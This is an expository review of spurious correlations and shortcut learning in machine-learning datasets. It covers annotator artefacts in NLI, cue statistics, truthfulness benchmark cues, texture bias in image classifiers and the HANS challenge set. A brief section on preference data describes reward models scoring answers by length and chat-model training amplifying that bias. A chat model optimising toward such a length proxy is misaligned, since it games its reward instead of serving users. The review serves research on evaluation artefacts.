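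A drop could also mean that the new writers' questions were harder. To check this, they held out one productive writer at a time and moved between 10% and 30% of that writer's examples into the training set, keeping the set's size constant. If the questions were harder, accuracy should have stayed low. Instead, accuracy on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points for each of the five writers, so BERT had done worse because it had not been trained on their personal style. Accuracy on MultiNLI hardly changed.

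MultiNLI still has strong cues in its hypotheses, so most of them probably come from habits that its workers share. Geva and colleagues recommend that different people write the training and test sets. This would expose the personal habits in OpenBookQA, but if the new workers also used "not" to write false sentences, a model that relied on that shortcut would still score well.

### When a single word predicts the label

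Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a standard for deciding which correlations are spurious. In a "competency problem", no single feature of the input, such as the presence of one word, by itself gives any information about the label. If there are two labels, each word must occur equally often with both. They argue that the meaning of a text comes from how its words combine. "Amazing" usually signals praise in a film review, but a competent reader knows that it can follow "not" or be sarcastic. Gardner and colleagues accept that the word is useful for sorting real reviews, but they want to remove its correlation with praise from datasets meant to test whether a machine understands language.

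They then show how a small bias in the writers breaks this standard. Suppose a writer thinks of examples from a perfectly balanced distribution with labels 1 and 0. Whenever an example combines a certain word with label 0, the writer rejects it with probability $r$ and thinks of another. Before any rejections, half of the examples with the word have each label. All those with label 1 survive, but only a fraction $1-r$ of those with label 0 do, so the share with label 1 becomes

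$$p(y=1 \mid \text{word}) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}}{\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

If the writer rejects one in ten such examples, the share is 52.6% instead of 50%. Collecting more examples in the same way doesn't bring it back to 50%. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the outcome resembles the biases found in datasets, not that people work like this.

To tell a bias from chance, they calculate a z-statistic for each word and label:

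$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the word occurs, $\hat{p}$ is the share of those occurrences that have the label, and $p_0$ is the share expected without bias. The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation, which shrinks as $n$ grows. For the writer who rejects one in ten, $z$ is about 0.5 after 100 occurrences of the word and 5.3 after 10,000. The bias is the same size in both cases, but it can be distinguished from chance only in the larger dataset.

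SNLI has three labels, so $p_0$ is 1/3. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, give word counts for a third of its training data, in which "Nobody" occurs 592 times, 93% of them in contradictions. Its z-value for contradiction is therefore

$$z = \frac{0.93 - 0.333}{\sqrt{0.333 \times 0.667 / 592}} = \frac{0.597}{0.0194} \approx 31$$

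Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words. At a significance level of 1%, about 280 unbiased words would have appeared biased by chance, so they divided the level by 28,000, which raises the threshold for $z$ to about 5. The $z$-value for "nobody" is far above that. "Sleeping" has a smaller share of contradictions (84%) than "nobody", but its $z$-value is higher, at about 45, because it occurs 1,747 times.

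The test detects slight biases in common words, which a ranking by PMI would miss. A word that occurs 100 times must appear with one label 57% of the time to cross the threshold, while one that occurs 10,000 times needs only 35.7%. In SNLI, the words with the highest z-values for "neutral" were "for" and "to". A high z-value is strong evidence that a correlation exists, but the correlation may be too weak to help a model much.

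Gardner and colleagues therefore checked whether a trained model responded to such words. They gave single words as input to ALBERT, a relative of BERT, after it had been trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-values and the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the label a higher probability for the high-scoring words than for the low-scoring ones, by 14.7 points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. This suggests that ALBERT had learned the correlations, though they acknowledge that a model may treat a lone word differently from a word in a sentence.

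Under their model of bias, hiring more workers would help if each worker is biased towards different words, because the biases tend to cancel out. They don't cancel if all the workers read the same instructions or share the same stereotypes, which fits the shared habits in MultiNLI.

Editing the examples afterwards can fail too. Suppose "amazing" is correlated with praise, and editors rewrite every review so that its label flips but "amazing" stays. In the edited reviews, the word predicts criticism as well as it used to predict praise. Gardner and colleagues prove, under strong independence assumptions, that edits remove the correlation if they flip the label half the time. In a set of edited film reviews where the label always flipped, they saw no improvement in the word statistics. In a set of yes/no questions where edits flipped the label a little less than half the time for a typical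 word, nearly all the correlations fell to chance level.

### Pizza, sushi and negation

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that this standard groups very different correlations together. In his example, restaurant reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi. Suppose 40% of the reviews praise pizza, 40% criticise sushi, 10% criticise pizza and 10% praise sushi. "Pizza" is informative because 80% of the reviews that mention it are positive. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" leaves the review positive, so the label is invariant to this change.

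"Delicious" is also informative about the label, but replacing it with "greasy" does change the label. Eisenstein expects the correlation with "pizza" to be less reliable, because how often people praise a dish varies from place to place, while the meaning of "delicious" rarely changes.

A label can also depend on words that carry no information about it individually. If "was delicious", "wasn't delicious", "was disappointing" and "wasn't disappointing" occur equally often, each word is as common in positive phrases as in negative ones. The data then meet Gardner and colleagues' standard, yet changing any word reverses the meaning. Reviewers would have to write "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was delicious" to produce this balance. Ordinary text fails the standard even if nobody who wrote or labelled it was biased, and a larger vocabulary and grammar add more conditions.

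Eisenstein recommends focusing on words that help predict the label even though changing them should not affect it. Word counts can't identify these words, because someone has to know which changes should matter for the task.

This rule works well for pizza but not for negation in NLI, because removing "not" from the bamboo seller's sentence changes the correct label. Eisenstein acknowledges that neither criterion treats negation differently from an adjective such as "delicious". *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that cues like negation, on which the label partly depends, are more common in language tasks than irrelevant ones. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, describes the link between negation and contradiction as present in crowdsourced data but absent from text produced under more natural conditions.

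### Why balancing every word is not enough

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept that any word can mislead a model, but argue that balancing single words leaves other shortcuts. In their example training set, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative, so every word occurs once with each label. A model could fit these phrases by learning what the words mean or by memorising the four word pairs. If it memorised the pairs, it would get "not very good" wrong because the phrase contains "very good", and it could only guess at "good" alone.

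By the same reasoning, word pairs need balancing too. But if each of the four pairs appeared equally often with both labels, a model could learn nothing about the label from the dataset. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all information about the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing could remove every spurious correlation and still leave enough information to learn from.

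The extreme case is less damaging than it sounds, because the longest combination is the whole text. The model is supposed to learn the correlation between a whole text and its label, so there is no reason to balance whole texts. Schwartz and Stanovsky also grant that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and improve performance on new data, so a partly balanced dataset may still be worth having, even though their argument rules out a perfectly balanced one.

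Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that perfectly balanced data would be desirable. Texts leave much unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with likely assumptions. Someone who asks without context who the president of the United States is probably means the current one, although the answer would be different in a conversation about 2019 or *The West Wing*. Similarly, people are usually happy to receive a gift, but a model trained on data where happiness and unhappiness follow gifts equally often would not learn to assume this. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, where they want to discourage models from relying on defaults.

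This objection applies more to training data than to test data. Test designers can balance examples of pleasing and disappointing gifts to check whether a model uses the context, while the training data keep the usual proportions. Gardner and colleagues wanted balanced data for testing and, more tentatively, for training.

Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather let models decline to answer when the context is insufficient. They tested a version of RoBERTa, trained on film reviews, on the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which could be praise or a complaint. The model classified it as positive with 99.99% confidence, apparently because of "great" and "surprise". They also suggest relying less on large crowdsourced training sets, since large language models can learn a task from a few examples or from instructions. This would reduce models' exposure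 to the correlations in those sets, but test sets can contain them too.

### Sentences written by language models

Language models can now write the datasets too, and classifiers can predict the label from the models' hypotheses alone more often than from the workers'. Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all released in 2023, the instructions that SNLI's workers had received and a third of the premises in its training set. They then trained two classifiers on each model's hypotheses alone, BERT and Naive Bayes, the second of which adds up the evidence from individual words as if they were independent of each other. They also checked the labels of 300 pairs from each source by hand.

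| Writer of the hypotheses | Naive Bayes accuracy (%) | BERT accuracy (%) | Labels the researchers agreed with (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI's workers | 64 | 72 | 92.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 80 | 86 | 83.7 |
| Llama 2 | 85 | 91 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4 | 92 | 96 | 94.3 |

GPT-4's labels were the most accurate and also the easiest to guess without the premise. One reason is that "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of its contradictions, over a fifth of the total. Like the workers' "sleeping", the phrase contradicts most captions. A BERT classifier trained on the workers' hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses and 72% on the workers' own, so GPT-4 apparently used many of the same cues more consistently. GPT-4 probably didn't copy its sentences from SNLI, since its hypotheses shared few words with the workers' hypotheses for the same premises.

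Some of the give-away words came from the instructions. The sample contradiction about the dogs contains "couch", which was a sign of contradiction both in Mistral's sentences and in the workers' sentences, where 81% of its 477 occurrences were in contradictions. This fits the suspicion that the example primed the workers.

### True answers that begin with "no"

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, reported similar cues in tests of whether language models tell the truth. They studied a version of TruthfulQA, a widely used set of questions that invite common misconceptions, in which each of 790 questions is paired with one correct and one incorrect answer. Their classifier had no access to the questions and used six features of an answer: whether it opened with a negation, how many negations it contained, how often it hedged with words like "probably", how many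 words it had, their average length, and how many different words it used.

A classifier using these six features labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, where guessing gives 50%. The word "no" appeared in 195 correct answers and 49 incorrect ones, and "nothing" in 61 correct answers and no incorrect ones. Namjoo and colleagues also measured the AUC, which is the probability that the classifier gives a random correct answer a higher score than a random incorrect one. The AUC was 0.715 with all six features and 0.592 without the two negation features.

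As in SNLI, the negations have a legitimate source, because the truth about a misconception is often that nothing happens or that the story is false. Namjoo and colleagues therefore advise caution in interpreting this cue. They also cite another group's experiment, in which a language model trained only on the answer choices reached 83%. That figure may partly reflect real knowledge, since a person can reject "You grow watermelons in your stomach" without seeing the question.

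The same six features revealed larger problems in some of the thirteen other benchmarks tested. On HaluEval QA, which pairs correct answers with ones invented by a language model, the features gave an accuracy of 94.4% and an AUC of 0.973. The invented answers averaged 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. In another benchmark, HaluBench, 10,000 of the 14,900 test examples were copied from HaluEval QA and have the same problem. The AUC was 0.641 for MultiNLI, 0.591 for SNLI and close to 0.5 for PIQA, a test of physical common sense. A dataset with a value near 0.5 may still contain artefacts, since the six features would miss a give-away word such as "sleeping".

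Namjoo and colleagues also tested whether classifiers trained on TruthfulQA pick up these cues. They built simple classifiers that used the internal representations of nine language models, and tested them on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the negations, the hedging and the greater length. The classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer in only 26.7% of pairs, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Training it on 476 TruthfulQA pairs selected to weaken the cues raised this to 45.0%, while random selections of the same size gave about 24%. Five of the nine classifiers improved by more than chance would explain. In some classifiers, the cues had therefore outweighed any information about truth. The experiment tested only these classifiers, so it doesn't show that the language models themselves would follow the cues when answering a question.

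### Longer answers in preference data

Human choices can introduce an artefact into a dataset even when people write none of the text. Developers of chat models collect preference data by showing people two answers to the same prompt and recording which one they choose. The developers train a reward model to predict these choices by giving each answer a score, and then train the chat model to produce answers that score highly. If people tend to choose longer answers, the reward model can learn to score answers by their length.

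*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) compared the lengths of chosen and rejected answers in a set of human preferences. The chosen answers averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, with medians of 739 and 716. The averages differ by less than 2%, and the paper concludes that length alone cannot distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones.

Even a small difference may matter, because training the chat model selects repeatedly for whatever the reward model scores highly. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), citing earlier experiments, reports that this training greatly amplifies a slight preference for length in the data. It also cites attempts to remove the correlation that lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where people did favour the longer answer. Schwartz and Stanovsky feared a similar effect from balancing. People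 often want more detail, which makes answers longer. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), more recent reward models can also wrongly penalise long answers.

### Dog breeds and the people who photograph them

ImageNet's workers only checked existing photographs, so its correlations must come mainly from the choice of classes, the photographers and the search engines. The clearest example of a photographer's habit is the tench, which BagNets recognised by the fingers of the person holding the fish.

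The BagNets' accuracy shows that small patches of ImageNet photographs predict the photographs' classes. A plausible conjecture is that the 120 dog breeds among these classes push networks towards texture, because many breeds have a similar build and the coat can help tell them apart. But a network could also use local shapes, such as the ears or the muzzle. Researchers could test the conjecture by training the same network on the same photographs twice, once with the separate breeds and once with a single class for dogs, and comparing how much each version relies on texture.

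Eisenstein's distinction suggests that texture could be spurious for some ImageNet classes but not others. Most people would still call a cat with an elephant's skin a cat, so the correct label stays the same. But if a dog had the coat of another breed with the same build, the correct label could change.

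## Images in which shape and texture disagree

Geirhos and colleagues used images in which shape and texture point to different labels, such as a cat with elephant skin, because accuracy on ordinary photographs cannot show which of the two a network relies on. They showed the images to people and to four CNNs trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

### Outlines, edges and textures alone

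They began with simpler images that contain mainly one of the two cues. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, bottle, car and knife. They converted these into greyscale versions, solid black silhouettes, and line drawings produced by an automatic edge detector. They also collected 48 pictures of textures, three per category. The animal textures usually showed skin or fur, while those for man-made objects often showed many objects of the same kind.

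People and networks recognised nearly all the photographs, greyscale versions and textures. The networks were certain to get the photographs and textures right, because Geirhos and colleagues had replaced any image that any of the four networks got wrong. The networks were much less accurate than people on silhouettes, and the gap was wider on line drawings.

These results suggest that the networks make poor use of shape, but the networks may also have struggled because they had not been trained on line drawings. CNNs often fail on images whose overall statistics differ from those of their training photographs. A network could rely on outlines in photographs and still fail to recognise the same outline as thin lines on a blank page. Geirhos and colleagues therefore turned to images that have surface detail everywhere, as photographs do, but contain competing shape and texture cues.

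### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues made these images by style transfer. They adjusted each image until a CNN's responses at each position resembled its responses to an object photograph, and the Gram matrices of those responses resembled those for a texture picture. They made five images for each of the 16 × 16 combinations of shape and texture categories, or 1,280 in all. They excluded 80 of these from the analysis because the shape and texture came from the same category.

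Ten people each viewed all 1,280 images, which took 47 minutes. In each trial a small square appeared for 300 milliseconds to fix the viewer's gaze, and then the image appeared for 300 milliseconds according to the paper's main text, or 200 according to its appendix. A noise pattern followed for 200 milliseconds to limit further processing in the viewer's visual system, since the networks process an image in a single pass from the first layer to the last. The viewer then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture.

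For the networks, Geirhos and colleagues converted the 1,000 ImageNet classes into the same 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat". An answer could match the shape, the texture or neither. The shape bias ignores the answers that match neither:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

| Observer | Shape answers (%) | Texture answers (%) |
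|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9 | 4.1 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 | 82.8 |

The bias towards texture also appeared in CNNs that were much deeper, wider or more compact, and in a ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs. But a ResNet-50 trained on stylised photographs had a shape bias of 81%, so the architecture doesn't make a texture bias unavoidable.

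Baker, Lu and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018). They filled the silhouette of one object with the texture of another, and the networks' answers again followed the texture more than the shape. Geirhos and colleagues also tried filled silhouettes, as a check on style transfer. People still mostly chose the shape, but the networks' texture bias was weaker. Filled silhouettes are harder to interpret because, as Tartaglini, Vong and Lake point out in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022), the filling can erase contours inside the first object, such as a cat's eyes, and add recognisable parts of the second.

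### Texture in the background

Style transfer covers the whole picture, so the elephant skin fills the background as well as the cat. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) suspected that this gave texture an unfair advantage. They removed the texture outside the object and tested an ordinary ResNet-50 without retraining it. They report the shape bias and the share of images that received either the shape or the texture label. Multiplying the two gives the separate shape and texture shares in the last two columns.

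| Test images | Shape bias (%) | Shape answers (% of all images) | Texture answers (% of all images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4 | 14.1 | 51.7 |
| Object on a landscape | 55.2 | 32.5 | 26.3 |
| Object on white | 66.3 | 44.0 | 22.3 |
| Object on white, half size | 87.7 | 50.1 | 7.0 |
| Object on white, quarter size | 89.1 | 38.0 | 4.7 |

When Wolff and Wolff gradually faded the background texture back in, the texture bias rose roughly linearly. They had predicted the effect of object size from geometry, since halving an object's width and height halves the length of its outline but quarters the area available for texture.

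The same network with the same weights can have a measured shape bias anywhere from 21% to 89%, depending on how much of each cue the test images contain. A white background removes texture, but it also makes the outline stand out more sharply than in most photographs, so the 66.3% is no more the network's "true" shape bias than the 21.4%.

Wolff and Wolff suspect that the amount of a cue matters more than its type. To test this, they trained small ResNets on artificial images made from three shapes, three textures and four colours. Each class had two of these features, for example a plus sign and a blue circle. They then tested the networks on pairs of features from different classes. The networks more often chose the class of the feature that covered more pixels, whether it was a shape, texture or colour, and swapping the sizes of the large and small features reversed the ranking. They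 chose a feature's class less often if the feature's colour had varied during training, if it resembled the feature of another class, or if it was missing from some training examples. However, these images were very simple and lacked the variation in outline that pose and viewpoint give a real object such as an elephant.

Tartaglini and colleagues tested more kinds of model, using a procedure from research on children. If an adult calls an unfamiliar object a "dax" and asks which other objects are daxes, children from about the age of two tend to choose one with the same shape. In the version for networks, each trial has an anchor image, a second image with the same shape, and a third with the same texture. The trial counts as a shape decision if the network's internal representation of the anchor is closer to that of the second image than to that of the third. This procedure doesn't require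 discarding any answers.

With the texture-filled backgrounds, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 chose shape in about 2% of trials. With white backgrounds it chose shape slightly more than half the time, and two vision transformers (a newer design of network) did so in 70% to 80% of trials. But an untrained ResNet-50, with random weights, also favoured shape. The two images with the same shape had identical outlines in identical positions, so their pixels overlapped, and this alone may have made them similar. When Tartaglini and colleagues moved the objects to random positions, all the models still favoured shape. When the shapes and textures were also unfamiliar, the untrained network chose shape at about the rate expected by chance, and some trained networks favoured texture in large objects.

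### Why people chose the shape

The people in the original experiment saw the same texture-filled backgrounds as the networks and still chose the shape 95.9% of the time, so the background alone cannot explain the difference between people and networks.

Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that the answer icons, which showed objects by their shape, may have influenced people. Geirhos and colleagues had asked one further group to ignore texture and another to ignore shape. The group told to ignore texture answered almost exactly like the people given neutral instructions. The group told to ignore shape still had a shape bias of about 70%, which Geirhos and colleagues take as a sign that people find it very hard to ignore shape. Since both groups clicked on the same icons, their answers don't rule out an effect of the icons. Replacing the icons with written names would test for it.

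People may also have been unable to recognise many of the textures. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 22 people to name both the shape category and the texture category of images from the set. They got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. Kim and colleagues also measured how far the raters agreed with each other, using Fleiss' kappa:

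$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P$ is the observed rate of agreement between pairs of raters and $P_e$ is the rate expected by chance, so a kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. The shape is sometimes unrecognisable too, as in one example of a keyboard with elephant texture.

Suppose people recognise the shape in 78% of images and the texture in 42%, independently of each other, and choose at random when they recognise both. Their shape bias would be about 71% even though they had no preference. If they always chose the shape when they recognised both, it would be about 89%. The original participants' shape bias was higher still, so Kim and colleagues' raters cannot have been fully comparable to them. This rough calculation suggests that people do prefer shape, but unrecognisable textures made the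 preference look stronger than it was.

### What the score leaves out

Kim and colleagues also criticise the formula because it doesn't measure how often a model recognises each cue. A model that gives the shape label for 8% of images and the texture label for 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does a model that gives them for 80% and 20%.

Wolff and Wolff's results include a real case of this problem. When they shrank the objects from half size to quarter size, the shape bias rose from 87.7% to 89.1%, although the share of images the network labelled by shape fell from 50% to 38%. Kim and colleagues found something similar when they stored ResNets' numbers at decreasing precision, down to two bits each. The networks became less accurate on ImageNet, but their shape bias rose.

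Another objection is that the scoring ignores every ImageNet class outside the 16 categories. If a network's top two answers are "rabbit" and "cat", and rabbits are not among the 16 categories, the experiment records "cat". For an image with a cat's outline, this counts as recognising the shape, even though the network's top answer was wrong. Across a group of ImageNet-trained CNNs, Kim and colleagues counted 20% correct shape answers and 30% correct texture answers with the 16 categories, but only 4% and 21% when all 1,000 classes were allowed.

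The restriction's effect on shape bias depends on the model. It makes little difference for an ordinary ResNet-50, which scores 22% with the restricted list and 18% or 19% without it (the paper's appendix gives both figures). For a ResNet-50 trained to withstand large adversarial perturbations (pixel changes chosen to cause mistakes), the restriction raises the score from 74% to 90%. One justification for the restriction is that people also had only 16 categories to choose from.

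Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, object that the images are artificial and that researchers chose the textures by hand, so the test cannot reveal unexpected links between textures and objects. To measure the role of texture in real photographs, they first gave a network thousands of texture pictures and recorded which objects it predicted for each kind of texture. They then assigned each photograph the texture that had produced the most similar predictions. Accuracy differed by up to 66 points between photographs with the usual texture for their class and those with another. In a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, more than 90% had an unusual texture for their class.

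Part of this difference comes from the method, which infers a photograph's texture from the network's output. If a network misclassifies a snake as a honeycomb, its output resembles its outputs for honeycomb-like textures, so the method tends to assign the photograph one of those textures. Hoak and colleagues checked the method against people, who chose the same texture from four options in 61% of cases, where guessing would give 25%. The method therefore detects something visible in the photographs, but the effect of texture is probably smaller than 66 points.

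### Shape and texture in separate images

Kim and colleagues propose a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, which shows the two cues in separate images. It has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral, with 300 images for each. The shape images show an object's contours as white lines on black. For the texture images, a program cuts patches from inside an object and rearranges them. Agreement among the 66 people who labelled these images was much higher than for the old ones, with a kappa of 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

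The new score uses all 1,000 ImageNet classes and gives partial credit. Each image scores 1 divided by the correct category's rank in the network's answers, so it scores 1 if that category comes first and 1/100 if it comes hundredth. The average over the shape images is the network's shape sensitivity, and the average over the texture images is its texture sensitivity. Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. The table compares some of the results with the shape bias that Kim and colleagues measured on the old images. In BagNet-9, each feature depends on a patch only 9 pixels wide.

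| Model | Shape bias, old images (%) | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 6.5 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.2 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-152 | 29.4 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-50, blended training photographs | 20.5 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 73.8 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The result for BagNet-9 supports the new measure because it is what one would expect from a network that cannot take in a whole outline. The last two rows show what the old score can miss. Training ResNet-50 on photographs blended together made it much better at recognising shapes and somewhat better at recognising textures, but hardly changed its shape bias. Adversarial training more than tripled its shape bias but made the network worse at recognising both shapes and textures.

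The choice of measure also affects whether favouring shape appears to help accuracy. On the old images, ResNet-50s trained in different ways were more accurate on ImageNet if they favoured texture, but among different architectures trained similarly, the more accurate ones favoured shape. With REFINED-BIAS, a stronger preference for shape went with higher accuracy in both comparisons. Among the ResNet-50s, higher sensitivity to either cue also went with higher accuracy.

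Kim and colleagues judged their benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, partly by whether its results matched their expectations. They assumed that several training methods would raise shape preference and that adversarial training would not. The results from REFINED-BIAS fitted all of these assumptions, while those from the old images did not. But one purpose of such a test is to determine whether adversarial training makes networks favour shape. The result also depended on the choice of categories. In categories without a distinctive shape or texture, even training aimed at shape had no detectable effect on the measure (p = 0.92).

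REFINED-BIAS contains no images in which shape and texture conflict. It measures how well a model can classify images using each cue alone, so its "shape preference" depends on how easy the chosen shape images, such as hourglasses, are compared with the chosen texture images, such as strawberries. An ordinary ResNet-50 does about equally well on both tasks, yet when the cues conflict and it picks one of them, it picks texture nearly four times out of five. These findings are compatible because a model can use either cue and still prefer one. The benchmark is better understood as an improved version of the silhouette and edge tests that Geirhos and colleagues set aside, although Kim and colleagues present it as a more precise test of preference.

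### Vision transformers

Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and, in each layer, combine the representation of every patch with those of all the others. This lets them relate distant parts of an object from the first layer. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) describes ViT-22B, one version of which reached a shape bias of 87%, the highest recorded for a vision model at the time.

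Architecture alone doesn't explain ViT-22B's score. CMT-B, which combines a transformer with convolutions and was trained only on ImageNet, scored about 30% in Kim and colleagues' tests, close to ResNet-152's score. ViT-22B was far larger and was trained on about 4 billion images before its final training on ImageNet. Its score could come from its size, its data or both. Separating the two effects would require training models that differ only in size or only in data.

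### Can a prompt change the answer?

In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. An image encoder converts the picture into numerical representations, and a language model uses them to write the answer. The encoder often comes from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Gavrikov and colleagues showed the models the original cue-conflict images and asked them to choose from the 16 categories or write a short description.

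In the multiple-choice task, the models' shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, well above ResNet-50's but well below people's. Most of the advantage over ResNet-50 seems to come from the models' image encoders. Gavrikov and colleagues compared eleven models with their own encoders, and the changes in shape bias ranged from a fall of 9.5 points to a rise of 7.4 and averaged almost exactly zero. Only four were statistically significant, two in each direction. They argue that language makes the models favour shape more than their encoders do. The stronger evidence for this is that most of the models scored higher than a widely used version of CLIP, which scored about 60% without a language model.

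Prompts could shift the bias somewhat. Asking for the shape usually made little difference compared with a neutral question, while asking for the texture had more effect. Gavrikov and colleagues also had a language model repeatedly write new prompts, using feedback on how earlier ones scored. For one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, the resulting prompts moved the shape bias as low as 49% and as high as 72%, with little change in the share of images that received either the shape or the texture label. The search used the test images, so the results don't show how well the prompts would work on other images. The people whom Geirhos and colleagues told to ignore shape also shifted only partway towards texture.

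The prompts worked even though a model's answer usually showed no sign of the cue it had not followed. Gavrikov and colleagues could inspect the probabilities of three models, and each gave nearly all of the probability to a single answer. In one, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and texture categories were the top two answers for only 17.7% of images. The effect of the prompts suggests that the encoder often passes on information about both cues and that the language model then bases its answer on one, though someone who looked only at the answers could conclude that the model had not detected the other.

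The commercial models in the study included GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. GPT-4V leaned more towards texture than most of the others, but it refused to answer about 10% of the multiple-choice questions, and refusals don't count towards the shape bias score. Published scores for the successors of these models are hard to find, and Kim and colleagues' comparison does not include any, so newer chat models may not fall in the same range. According to Gavrikov and colleagues, the only models known in 2024 to match people's shape bias were classifiers built from image generators.

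Researchers still use conflicting images to evaluate new training methods. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift towards shape in image encoders trained with language. It uses its own set of small conflicting images, so its results are not directly comparable with the earlier scores. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports a similar shift on the test by Geirhos and colleagues, in a model trained to imitate another model that works with edge-like data. Citing experiments by Burgert and colleagues that weaken one cue at a time, it describes the result as a change in preference and not as proof that the model relies less on texture. This interpretation is right because the test measures which cue a model follows when the two disagree, in images that contain a particular amount of each.

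## Sentences on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer

A challenge set is the counterpart in language research of the cat in elephant skin. Its designers guess which shortcut a model may have learned, then write test examples on which that shortcut gives the wrong answer. Each example has an official right answer, which the cue-conflict images do not have. For instance, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor", so a model that answers "entailment" is wrong.

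### Three heuristics

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a challenge set that targets three heuristics a model might learn from MultiNLI. With each heuristic, the model infers entailment from words that the premise and hypothesis share.

| Heuristic | What the premise supposedly entails | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
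|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made up of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | Any complete unit of its grammatical structure | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is a special case of the lexical overlap heuristic. All three require comparing the premise with the hypothesis, so a classifier given only the hypothesis cannot use them.

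McCoy and colleagues expected models to learn these heuristics because they usually work on MultiNLI. In the training set, 2,419 hypotheses use only words from their premise, and the premise entails 2,158 of them (89%). The share is about 95% for subsequences and for constituents. Of the 261 exceptions to lexical overlap, 133 have a negation in the premise that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these by learning a second shortcut, that a missing negation means contradiction, and still rely on lexical overlap in other cases.

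McCoy and colleagues generated the HANS sentences from templates with a program. One template for the subsequence heuristic pairs "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" with "The [noun 2] [verb]", as in "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Each heuristic has five templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. With 1,000 pairs per template, HANS has 30,000 pairs. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis just for being absurd. They also used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training set in each construction the test requires.

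HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment. The models were trained on MultiNLI's three labels, so McCoy and colleagues counted answers of either "neutral" or "contradiction" as non-entailment.

They tested the Decomposable Attention Model, which ignores word order; ESIM, which reads a sentence word by word; SPINN, which receives the grammatical structure as part of its input; and BERT. Each of the last two columns in the table gives three numbers, for lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent items, in that order.

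| Model | MultiNLI test accuracy (%) | HANS, heuristic right (%) | HANS, heuristic wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 99 / 100 / 97 | 1 / 2 / 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 / 100 / 99 | 1 / 2 / 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 / 96 / 93 | 2 / 6 / 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 / 99 / 98 | 16 / 4 / 16 |

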